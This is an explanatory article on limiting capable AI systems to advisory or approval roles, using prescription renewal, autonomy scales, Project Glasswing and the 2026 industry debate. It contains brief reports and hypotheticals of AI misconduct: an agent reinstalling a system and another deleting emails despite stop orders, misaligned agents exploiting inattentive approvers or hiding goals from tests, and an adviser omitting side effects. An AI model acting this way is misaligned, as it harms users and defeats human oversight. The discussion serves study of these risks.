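# Restricting capable AI to an advisory role

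## What does it mean to deploy an AI below what it can do?

An AI system in an advisory role supplies information or recommendations and leaves the action to a person. Some systems can only advise, such as a weather model, which can forecast a storm but cannot cancel a flight. Others could carry out the task themselves, but their developer, owner or regulator allows them only to advise. Engineers faced this choice long before modern AI, in submersibles, aircraft and factories. It now comes up in many more kinds of work because AI agents, which are programs built around a language model, can browse the web, write code and operate other software with little help.

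A patient is running out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. An AI system asks her about side effects and recent illnesses, checks her other medicines for interactions and concludes that a renewal is appropriate. The system's owner can set up the next step in different ways. The system could send its conclusion to a doctor, who decides whether to write the prescription. It could prepare the prescription itself and send it to the pharmacy once a doctor agrees. Or it could send the prescription without involving a doctor. The model, the interview and the conclusion are the same in each case.

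Utah has put the last two of these arrangements into a contract with Doctronic, a health technology company. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company's AI to renew any of 192 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days, provided a clinician has already prescribed the drug. The list excludes controlled substances. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The AI's permissions therefore change after patient 250 even if the software stays the same. About three months after launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the office's status page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

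An AI system's capability is what it can do when nothing restricts it, and its authority is what it is allowed to do in a given deployment. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which its AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. This is limited evidence of capability, since the clinician could be wrong and an urgent-care visit differs from a prescription renewal. The AI's authority came from officials. State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, as Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explained, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Either the state office or the company can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which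 would remove the AI's authority without changing its capability.

People can also dispute an AI's authority separately from its capability. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answered a letter of concern about the state's pilot from 11 of the 14 members of its medical licensing board. Authority can also grow one task at a time. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Utah let a different company's AI write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. The same round of approvals covered another refill program and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

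An advisory limit is a rule or design that lets an AI only inform or recommend, even though it could act. In an approval role, the AI prepares an action and carries it out only after a person agrees. An AI acts autonomously when it takes a step that no person has specifically approved. When models can handle more autonomy than people give them, the gap is called deployment overhang.

### Where an advisory limit cuts a task

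A task has several parts, and a machine can take over some of them and leave the rest. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the standard division into four stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate different stages to different levels. The degree of automation is how much of this sequence the machine performs.

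Doctronic's workflow fits the scheme closely. The AI acquires information when it reads a photograph of the pill bottle, queries a prescription database and takes the patient's history. It analyses that information when it checks for drug interactions, new side effects and overdue laboratory tests. It selects an action when it decides whether to renew the drug or refer the case to a physician. Sending the prescription to the pharmacy carries out the action.

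An advisory limit normally lets the AI select an action but not execute it. The AI may recommend "renew for 90 days", and a person does the rest. A stricter limit stops the AI one stage earlier, so it gives the doctor a history and a list of interactions but no recommendation. Both limits count as advisory, but only the stricter one requires the doctor to form her own judgment instead of letting her simply accept the AI's. By contrast, an AI in an approval role performs every stage, but waits for a signature before execution.

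An older scale covers similar ground in finer steps. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up at MIT in 1978, in a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, to lay out the options open to a designer. Their original table ran to three pages. Most later writers use a condensed list like this one:

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does the whole task |
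| 2 | Lays out the full range of options |
| 3 | Cuts the range to a handful |
| 4 | Recommends a single option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person agrees |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports what it did |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it judges a report worthwhile |
| 10 | Runs the whole task without regard to the person |

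Levels 2 to 4 fall within an advisory limit, and level 5 is the approval role. Level 6 counts as autonomous action despite its apparent similarity to level 5, because a doctor who is away from her desk when the time runs out has not consented. Utah's plan starts at level 5 and moves to something like level 7 from patient 251.

A well-known weakness of the scale is that it has only one dimension, so a larger role for the machine always means a smaller one for the person. It mostly covers who chooses and carries out an action, and largely leaves out who gathers and interprets the information. The four stages fix this by rating each separately. A system that reads every record in a hospital but changes none of them scores high on acquisition and analysis and zero on execution, which no single number describes well.

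### The user's role as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the user's role. They vary that role while keeping everything else fixed: a model that can operate a computer, its set of tools, an ordinary desktop machine, and a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

As an operator, the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. As a collaborator, the user edits a plan that the agent has drafted and splits the work with it, perhaps keeping the data analysis and leaving the reading to the agent, and can take back any part at any time. A consultant has less control, because the agent plans and does the work, and the user may have no way to edit its output or take over directly.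 The agent does ask the consultant which areas of the literature deserve a closer look, and revises its work when told to. An approver hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle, such as a missing password, or needs approval for a consequential step. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement, and they argue that it is "a deliberate design decision", separate from capability. If the same model with the same tools can appear in all five versions of the running example, then the model and tools cannot determine the version. The example is a thought experiment with no measurements behind it, but one possible case is enough to make the point. Feng and colleagues also grant that capability influences autonomy in practice. A developer can always make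 a strong agent stop and ask, but letting a weak agent run alone works only where the task is simple and well defined.

They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has a lot of agency but little autonomy. A designer can therefore restrain an agent by taking away tools, which reduces its agency, or by requiring consultation, which reduces its autonomy.

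None of the five roles is quite the same as an advisory limit. Even an operator's agent may carry out a suggestion once the user approves it. At the other end, the observer's agent browses, downloads data and runs code entirely on its own, then hands over a report. That agent is an adviser on whatever the user does about the economy after reading it. An advisory limit therefore always applies to a particular action. An AI may gather and analyse information freely and still have no authority to take that action.

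The choice of role also affects what the user learns. Feng and colleagues recommend the operator and collaborator roles for people who are building a skill, because those roles keep them practising it. Without practice, people can lose skills they already have, which is called skill atrophy.

### Allowed autonomy, and what failure looks like

Feng and colleagues describe what each role looks like but give no procedure for choosing one. A group at ExxonMobil made this complaint in July 2026 and built a framework for the company's own reviews. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use two scales of five levels. One rates what a system can do, from C1, a model or tool that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system able to run an entire operation. The other rates what the organisation lets it do:

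- A1: a person calls on the agent for one bounded task at a time.
- A2: the agent recommends, and people carry out everything.
- A3: the agent carries out multi-step work under supervision.
- A4: people set goals and constraints beforehand and do not approve individual steps.
- A5: people set policy, and the agent makes and executes decisions within it.

The most important boundary for an advisory limit is between A2 and A3. According to Zheng and colleagues, a fault in an A2 agent's output can degrade a human decision, but the agent does not act on anything itself. From A3 upward, "failures become actions rather than advice". In the prescription example, a mistaken recommendation to renew goes to a doctor's inbox, where she may catch it. If a system that can transmit prescriptions makes the same mistake, a pharmacy may dispense the drug. The result is the same if the doctor follows the bad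 advice, so the benefit of an advisory limit depends on how much checking the person actually does.

A3 covers both approval roles, in which an agent needs approval for each action, and autonomous roles, in which an agent can act without approval so long as someone can reverse the action or contain its effects. Zheng and colleagues group these roles together on the basis of reversibility, but they warn that reversibility depends on the application. A team can undo a coding agent's change to a repository, for example, but not a command already sent to a chemical process.

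The company has deployed two systems below their rated capability. One finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that collects live readings from drilling sensors. It is rated C4 because it can pursue a goal through several steps, but it runs at A3 because a badly chosen repair could corrupt data that other systems depend on. Zheng and colleagues note that it could also run at A2, recommending repairs for people to carry out, without changing its capability rating.

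The other system helps engineers who must review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year from oil and gas operations. It queries databases, reads engineering drawings and runs physics-based calculations to size equipment. Its capability is rated C3, enough for supervised action, but the company keeps it at A2, which is purely advisory. Nobody can check its outputs against an independent record of the truth, and engineers cannot retrieve wrongly sized equipment once it is down the well. This fits the definition of an advisory limit above, even though the system routinely uses tools, because it has no power over the well. The two cases show that a large company can keep capability and permission separate in its paperwork and its software. Zheng and colleagues report no comparison of accidents or errors at different levels, so the cases don't show whether the lower setting made operations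 safer.

The two frameworks differ slightly on weak systems. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as a ceiling on allowed autonomy, and their table limits a simple tool to A1. The unsupervised calculator agent that Feng and colleagues describe would exceed that limit. Zheng and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly constrained scope. Both groups agree that a strong system's greater capability does not by itself justify greater authority.

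### Other ways of restricting an AI

An advisory limit leaves an AI system's knowledge in place and restricts what the system may do with it. Developers and governments also restrict AI in other ways that are easy to confuse with an advisory limit. A developer may withhold a model altogether, so nobody outside gets its advice either. Or it may try to remove dangerous knowledge, for instance by leaving certain texts out of the training data. That lowers the system's capability, and a system that doesn't know about drug interactions can't help a doctor or a pharmacy with them.

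An advisory limit also differs from training a model to refuse harmful requests, such as one for help making a poison. Refusal depends on the content or purpose of a request, while an advisory limit applies to tasks that everyone involved wants done. A system can have either restriction without the other. An AI that refuses to discuss poisons may have full authority to book and pay for flights, and an AI that is never allowed to act could still explain how to make a poison if nothing else prevents it. Limiting an AI to advice therefore doesn't reduce dangers that come from the information itself.

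### How advice shapes a decision

A person who receives advice keeps the formal power to decide, but the adviser has often done part of the deciding already. At level 3 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the machine has removed most of the options before anyone sees them, and at level 4 it has removed all but one. Suppose the renewal system shows the doctor a form with "90 days" filled in and a button marked "accept". She is free to type 30, just as she would be if the form listed 30, 60 and 90 days with the considerations for each, or left the field blank. But the three forms would probably lead to different prescriptions, so whoever sets the default or ranks the options is likely to influence her decision.

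Feng and colleagues give a small example of this. When it is time to write up the research, an agent whose user is an approver proposes a casual, bullet-pointed document and asks for confirmation. An agent whose user is a consultant may ask what she wants from the report. The approver has a real choice, because she can reject the proposal and see alternatives, but she starts from the agent's answer, while the consultant starts from her own. Feng and colleagues also worry that approvers will lose interest and approve actions without scrutiny, and that a misaligned agent, one whose objectives conflict with its user's, could exploit this to win approval for increasingly risky actions.

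People can err in two opposite ways when a machine advises them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when the doctor presses "accept" on a drug that the patient should have stopped taking. A wrongful override is rejecting a correct recommendation. If the doctor turns down a sound renewal and asks for an appointment first, the patient may run out of tablets while waiting.

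## Why hold back an AI that could act, and why not?

When a good prescription-renewal system sends recommendations to a doctor to check, most are correct, and most of her checks change nothing. Supporters of an advisory limit want her there to catch the wrong ones, and they also have concerns about responsibility and control that would remain even if the AI never made a mistake. Opponents object to the burden of checking and doubt whether it catches the errors.

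### Stopping an error in time

The simplest argument for an advisory limit is that AI systems make mistakes, and a person who sees a recommendation before anything happens will notice some of them. The limit should therefore prevent some of the harm that autonomous action would cause. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face go further. They argue that the more control people hand over, the greater the risk to them, and that developers should not build agents able to write and run their own code without human constraints. In one of their examples, from 1980, American warning computers falsely reported a large Soviet missile attack, and people caught the error by comparing the alarm with other warning systems.

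Agents pose a further difficulty because they can build on a mistake. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* gives the example of an agent asked to find an old email. The search fails, so the agent changes its script. The script produces an error, so it tries to repair the code. A software component is missing, so it installs one, which conflicts with something else. It may end by reinstalling the whole system without asking. Each step makes some sense given the one before, but a person doing the same work would have had several chances to stop. Interrupting the agent halfway may not work. The same post recounts a report by a security researcher at Meta that an agent handling her inbox began deleting messages and did not obey her instructions to stop.

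Some tasks leave no time for a person to check. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that a driverless car must avoid a collision in a split second, and that it would make a poor taxi if the passenger had to specify every action on the way. In other tasks a mistake does no lasting harm, and undoing the occasional bad result takes less work than inspecting every step. Even the United Nations University post would let AI act, but it recommends isolated computing environments, explicit permissions, ways to roll changes back, and approval gates for high-risk behaviour. The argument from error therefore makes a good case for a human check before steps that are hard to undo and slow enough to inspect, but gives little reason to make an AI ask before it renames a file.

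Errors also matter more when many copies of a model are at work. One doctor may know about a drug interaction that her colleague doesn't, but copies of a single model have the same gaps, so a mistake by one is likely to recur wherever the same circumstances arise. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled a version of this problem mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), where firms rank job applicants using either a shared algorithm or their own less accurate judgment. Each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, but when they all use it they make the same mistakes and can hire worse applicants overall. On this view, if a different person decided whether to act on each copy's advice, the same mistake would be less likely to recur everywhere.

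But those people break the pattern only if they check the recommendations. If every doctor presses "accept", a bad recommendation spreads as widely as a bad action would. Shared errors are easier to fix, though, because a developer who repairs the model repairs every copy, while nobody can update all the doctors in a state overnight. A deployer can also limit the damage by starting small, as Utah did when its contract with Doctronic required doctors to review the first 1,250 patients' renewals. This works well for common errors, but an error that affects one patient in 5,000 has about a 78 percent chance of not appearing among the first 1,250.

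### Goals that tests miss

Developers train a model by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, and the result may pursue something other than what they wanted. Tests can miss this if they never include a situation in which the intended and actual goals lead to different actions, or if the model recognises a test and behaves as its developers want. If such a model is also more capable than the people supervising it, they may be unable to correct it once it starts to act. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and colleagues conclude in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that building ever more capable agents is too dangerous. They propose an alternative called Scientist AI.

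Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing any outcome of its own. Its world model generates theories that could account for the data and gives each one a probability, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Suppose someone asks whether a drug will harm a patient. The system gives a 70 percent probability to a theory on which the risk is 1 percent, and a 30 percent probability to another on which the risk is 40 percent. Its answer is the weighted average, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 40 = 12.7 percent. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would have confidently put the risk at 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues would also use Scientist AI to supervise ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the agent could go ahead only if the estimate was below a set threshold.

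An advisory limit offers limited protection against a wrong goal. It removes the model's authority to act but doesn't change the goal, and the model still chooses what to tell the person it advises. For example, a model whose goal was to increase prescriptions could leave out a side effect when advising a doctor. Having to work through the doctor does slow the model down and give her a chance to notice the omission. How much this helps depends on whether she can judge the advice without relying on the model.

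Chai and Railton argue that acting is one of the main ways in which people and machines learn, because an action can turn out differently from what the agent expected. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, improved as its developers removed human input. A system that never acts might therefore learn less. But AlphaZero's bad moves harmed nobody, so a developer could let a system practise in simulation and withhold its authority everywhere else. Some useful systems also only make predictions. Chai and Railton mention AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as AI that people don't usually regard as an agent.

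A more awkward objection is that anyone with a good question-answering system can turn it into an agent. A short program could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. The safety of Scientist AI would then depend on what people connect to it, and many people expect market forces to favour agents. Bengio and colleagues set out a research plan but report no results from a working system, so their paper doesn't show how well the approach would work.

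### Responsibility and the value of deciding

Two further arguments would apply even to an AI that never made mistakes. The first starts from the premise that when a decision harms someone, somebody should be able to explain it, make amends and face a penalty. AI systems can do none of this in the ordinary sense. According to the United Nations University post, they "do not genuinely bear responsibility" and do not experience loss. It seems to follow that a person must make the decision.

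It follows only that some person or organisation must answer for the decision, as a car company answers for faulty brakes without having an engineer in the car. Requiring a signature can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), described how operators of automated systems take the blame for failures they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. A doctor who signs 300 prescription renewals in an afternoon is nominally answerable for them all, but has not had time to form a view on most of them. Answerability justifies an advisory limit only where the person has the time and information to decide. Otherwise, it is a better argument for making the deployer liable.

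The other argument is that people benefit from making their own decisions. In *Two models for agentic AI*, an essay in Gulf Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu contrasts AI that advises people with AI that acts on their behalf. He argues that making decisions and thinking about their outcomes affirms a person's sense of purpose, even when the information comes from a machine. In his view, much of life consists of discovering what we want, so an agent that computed the best choice and carried it out would take away part of what made the choice valuable.

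Acemoglu's argument is persuasive for decisions that express a person's values, such as whether to accept a risky operation, but much less so for errands. People already delegate a great deal to accountants, travel agents and spouses, and few seem to regret it. Renewing a lisinopril prescription teaches people little about themselves. If an AI agent handled the renewals and the tax return, they might have more time for choices they care about.

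His essay also contains an argument about bargaining that does not depend on the value of deciding. When a supplier has only one possible customer, both gain from a deal, but a customer known for never compromising can force the price down to the lowest the supplier will accept. Most people have neither the nerve nor the wish to bargain this way. An AI agent could be completely uncompromising, and if everyone had one, Acemoglu expects negotiations to come to resemble the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and both die if neither swerves. An AI adviser might recommend the same hard line, but a person would decide whether to take it.

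This thought experiment assumes that owners would make their agents inflexible. An owner who expected to meet similar agents would have a reason to choose one that can compromise, since she also loses if a deal collapses. The human check may also be weaker than it looks, because a manager under pressure to cut costs could follow the hard-line advice every time and tell the supplier that she has no choice.

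### Many small handovers

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that delegating all decisions to AI may be a mistake even if delegating each one is reasonable. Governments, companies and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to attend to what people want, and people lose the leverage to object. Losses in one area spread to others, for instance when the profits of an automated industry pay for political influence. On this account, people could permanently lose control over their future even if no AI tries to take it.

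Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, and the mathematician Alvin Moon have modelled part of this process. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains that they used social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, and tracked who belongs to the coalitions that can settle a question. For example, on a committee of five that decides by majority, three people can still carry any vote by agreeing if AI systems hold the other two seats. If a third seat goes to an AI, the people can no longer carry a vote without an AI's support, even though this handover changed only one seat, like the two before it.

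Boudreaux describes three ways in which people could lose influence. AI can replace them in a decision, as when a committee gives up its role, or it can join them as a voting member. It can also shape the options that people see, which he calls agenda control. An advisory limit stops AI from replacing people or voting alongside them, but it doesn't prevent agenda control, because advisers choose which options to present. A committee made up entirely of people could vote every week on shortlists written by an AI without learning what the AI had left off.

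One answer to Kulveit and colleagues is that people can control things they do not take part in. Shareholders direct companies where they have never worked, and retired people vote. As long as the law protects ownership and elections, an economy run by machines could still belong to people. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that laws need enforcers, who may also come to depend on AI. Boudreaux adds that people might have lost the skills to take control back, and that removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly.

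If the danger lies in the total, a rule for one task does little to reduce it. Watching trends across many tasks would make more sense, and Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a fall from 10 percent to 1 percent could mean that people have stopped thinking or that the advice has improved. Boudreaux says that AI has increased his agency by letting him write apps and build simulations, but that he now writes down his own ideas before consulting it because he expects to accept whatever it gives him.

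### The cost of waiting

The main argument against advisory limits is that correct recommendations do no good until someone acts on them. Skilled people are scarce, so if an AI makes proposals faster than people can review them, the proposals pile up and the delay harms someone. Once an AI performs a task more safely than people do, requiring a human decision also directly causes avoidable deaths. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that supporters of handing over some decisions make this argument about driverless cars. They say that when statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. Those statistics have to cover the conditions in which the cars will run. A low crash rate on dry city streets, for example, would not show that the cars are safer than human drivers on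 mountain roads in winter.

One example with public numbers is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, launched in April 2026 to find security flaws in important software. Much of the work is on open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. The model's role there is close to advisory, because it finds possible flaws and may propose repairs, but the maintainers decide whether to change the code. Outside security experts check some findings before the maintainers receive them.

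Anthropic (2026) reports on a dashboard that its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these, or about 17 percent, and judged 6,009 to be real. Maintainers had received 1,862 reports after this review and another 3,225 without it. The company calls human review "the rate limiting step" and acknowledges that it has not yet had the capacity to report some of the flaws it has confirmed.

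Repairs lagged further behind. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, of the individual findings in Anthropic's public ledger. He found 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers. Only 15 of the fixes had appeared since 8 September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). These counts alone don't show that AI does its part in hours and people cause months of delay.

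The gap also partly reflects how Anthropic counts. Its dashboard lists 629 flaws as patched, whereas the 217 are only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger, according to the German trade site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). The ledger leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Many maintainers had also probably had less than two months to respond, because Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries after 8 September.

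Some of the reports described nothing that needed fixing. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Maintainers also receive reports from elsewhere, and the Atlantic Council noted that the total number of security reports sent to curl had doubled in a year. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

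The same update reports that businesses using Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's own code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to the fact that these businesses were repairing their own software, while open-source fixes usually rely on volunteers and a formal reporting process. In a later version of the tool, a person must review and approve every patch, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, and the two groups may have faced flaws of different difficulty. But it suggests that requiring a person's approval need not cause a long delay when that person has the time, the knowledge and a reason to act.

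Removing one human check can also just move the work to someone else. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Maintainers who join the service, called OSS Scanner, agree to receive reports that no person has reviewed. They get the findings sooner but have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms themselves. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller scanning service, checks every finding before reporting it. It says that maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings. The site has an interest in the comparison and the numbers are small, but they fit the idea that better checking before reporting leads to more repairs.

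Anthropic now thinks the delay matters more than it used to, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) therefore shortened the period before the company may publish a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious cases and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. However, the delay had not yet led to many known attacks. VulnCheck had found evidence that attackers had used only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. That count leaves out unpublished flaws and attacks that nobody noticed, and VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells vulnerability data.

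The ledger is good evidence that human attention is scarce, but it doesn't show whether an AI with authority to change the code would do better. Finding out would require comparing projects that give an AI this authority with projects that don't, and counting both the flaws the AI fixed and the programs it broke.

### People with no expert to ask

Limits that let only professionals use an AI's advice raise a fairness problem. Richard and Daniel Susskind argue in *The Future of the Professions* (2015) that most people cannot afford first-rate professional help and that technology could make practical expertise far more widely available. If that is right, a tool that only a doctor may consult mainly benefits people who already have a doctor. Someone who can't get an appointment gets no help from either the doctor or the AI. Her alternative to the AI is no care at all, so even an AI somewhat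 worse than a good doctor could be a great improvement for her.

Advice is most useful to those who have the means to act on it. Glasswing offers a rough parallel. Businesses with staff to work on their own code could act quickly on what the models found, while volunteer maintainers with little spare time received thousands of reports and could act on few of them.

However, an AI limited to advice could still speak directly to the patient and leave the action to her. This helps where she can act for herself, for example by changing her diet or deciding to go to hospital. She still couldn't get a prescription drug, because the AI couldn't prescribe it. Letting the AI prescribe would solve that problem, but she would then have no expert to catch its mistakes. The fairness argument is therefore strongest where the AI has a good record among people like her, and where she can reach a human doctor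 if something goes wrong.

### When the reviewer adds errors

A reviewer can block good actions as well as bad ones, and simple arithmetic shows when this matters. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct recommendations that she rejects. Let *H* be the harm from a wrong action and *D* the harm from blocking a correct one. If the review itself costs *R* per case, it is worthwhile when

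*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *w* × *D* + *R*.

In an invented example, an AI makes recommendations on 1,000 renewals and is wrong in 20 of them. The doctor who reviews them catches half of the errors, so she prevents ten. She also rejects 1 percent of the 980 correct recommendations, which is about ten wrongful overrides. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, her review has no net benefit, even before counting her time. If a better model is wrong in only five cases, the same doctor prevents two or three errors and still makes about ten wrongful overrides. Her review is then worthwhile only if a wrong renewal does at least four times as much harm as a needless refusal. She is as good at her job as before, but because the AI has improved, her review may now do more harm than good.

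The two harms are rarely equal. A dangerous drug can kill a patient, while a needless appointment usually delays her by a few days, so *H* might be hundreds of times larger than *D*. That would justify reviewing even a very accurate system. The doctor may also know things that the AI does not, such as that the patient sounded confused on the phone, and an organisation can send the doctor only the cases where a mistake would be serious. But all of these quantities can change. A reviewer who sees an error once a month may pay less attention than one who sees an error every hour, and may also lose skill. Either would lower *c*. Studies of doctors who receive AI advice have found that good advice does not guarantee a good final decision.

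### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began quarrelling publicly over these arguments on 25 November 2026. Mills reported in the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. She also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told her that Anthropic trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

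Rivals presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" earlier that month.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, he wrote, and greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination, just as it would not justify autocracy. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic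 CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more AI agency in such cases is often "clearly desirable" and would save many lives. He also accepted that companies might need to slow or stop some deployments, either to limit job disruption or to keep AI from developing its successors without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic.

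Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task works well at the extremes. A driverless car completes a task when it takes a passenger to the airport, while an AI that set the speed limits would be governing. An AI that renews one prescription is also completing a task, but if it decided which patients across a state should get a scarce drug, it would be making public policy, even though each decision might look just like a renewal. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies to this middle ground, where a large number of completed tasks has much the same effect as governing, though nobody votes to be governed by AI. Amodei's distinction includes no threshold for the number of tasks that would amount to governing.

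Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He had a commercial interest in saying so, since Anthropic had first sold shares to the public the week before, and his competitors had an interest in making his company sound alarming. But he pointed to a real weakness in the debate, because a commitment to human control is vague about authority until it specifies who must approve what. All of these companies sell systems that carry out increasingly complex work, and in the reports neither Wang nor Altman named an action that his own company's products would leave to people.

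### Questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values. No experiment can show how much efficiency a society should give up to keep decisions in human hands. A great deal of it, however, depends on matters that people can measure, and the answers may differ from one task to the next:

- What share of an AI's errors do reviewers catch, and how many correct recommendations do they reject?
- How quickly does a wrong action cause harm, and can anyone reverse it?
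- Do reviewers tend to miss the same cases that the model gets wrong?
- Can tests detect a harmful goal in a model that behaves well while people are watching?
- What happens to people while they wait for a human decision, and what help would they get if the AI could not act?
- After people have delegated a kind of decision, do they still know enough to take it back, and do they ever do so?

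## Do doctors with AI advice do better than the AI alone?

Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 74 percent of a set of cases correctly, doctors with an AI's advice diagnose 82 percent, and the AI alone diagnoses 90 percent. A hospital deciding whether to buy the AI as an adviser should compare the first two figures, which favour buying it. A regulator deciding whether to keep the AI in an advisory role should compare the last two, which suggest that the limit leads to eight fewer correct diagnoses in every hundred cases.

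Most studies make only the first comparison. The second also needs a fair test of the AI on its own, which is impossible when it can't do part of the task, such as feeling a patient's abdomen. But many medical tasks consist of reading information and reaching a conclusion, and researchers can make both comparisons for those tasks.

### Two comparisons across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks ranging from diagnosing disease to spotting fake hotel reviews. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are mostly evidence about AI in an advisory role.

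Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result into Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.53 to 0.74. But they scored 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.39 lower. This standard is hard to beat because the researchers picked the better performer after seeing the scores, while a hospital would have to pick in advance.

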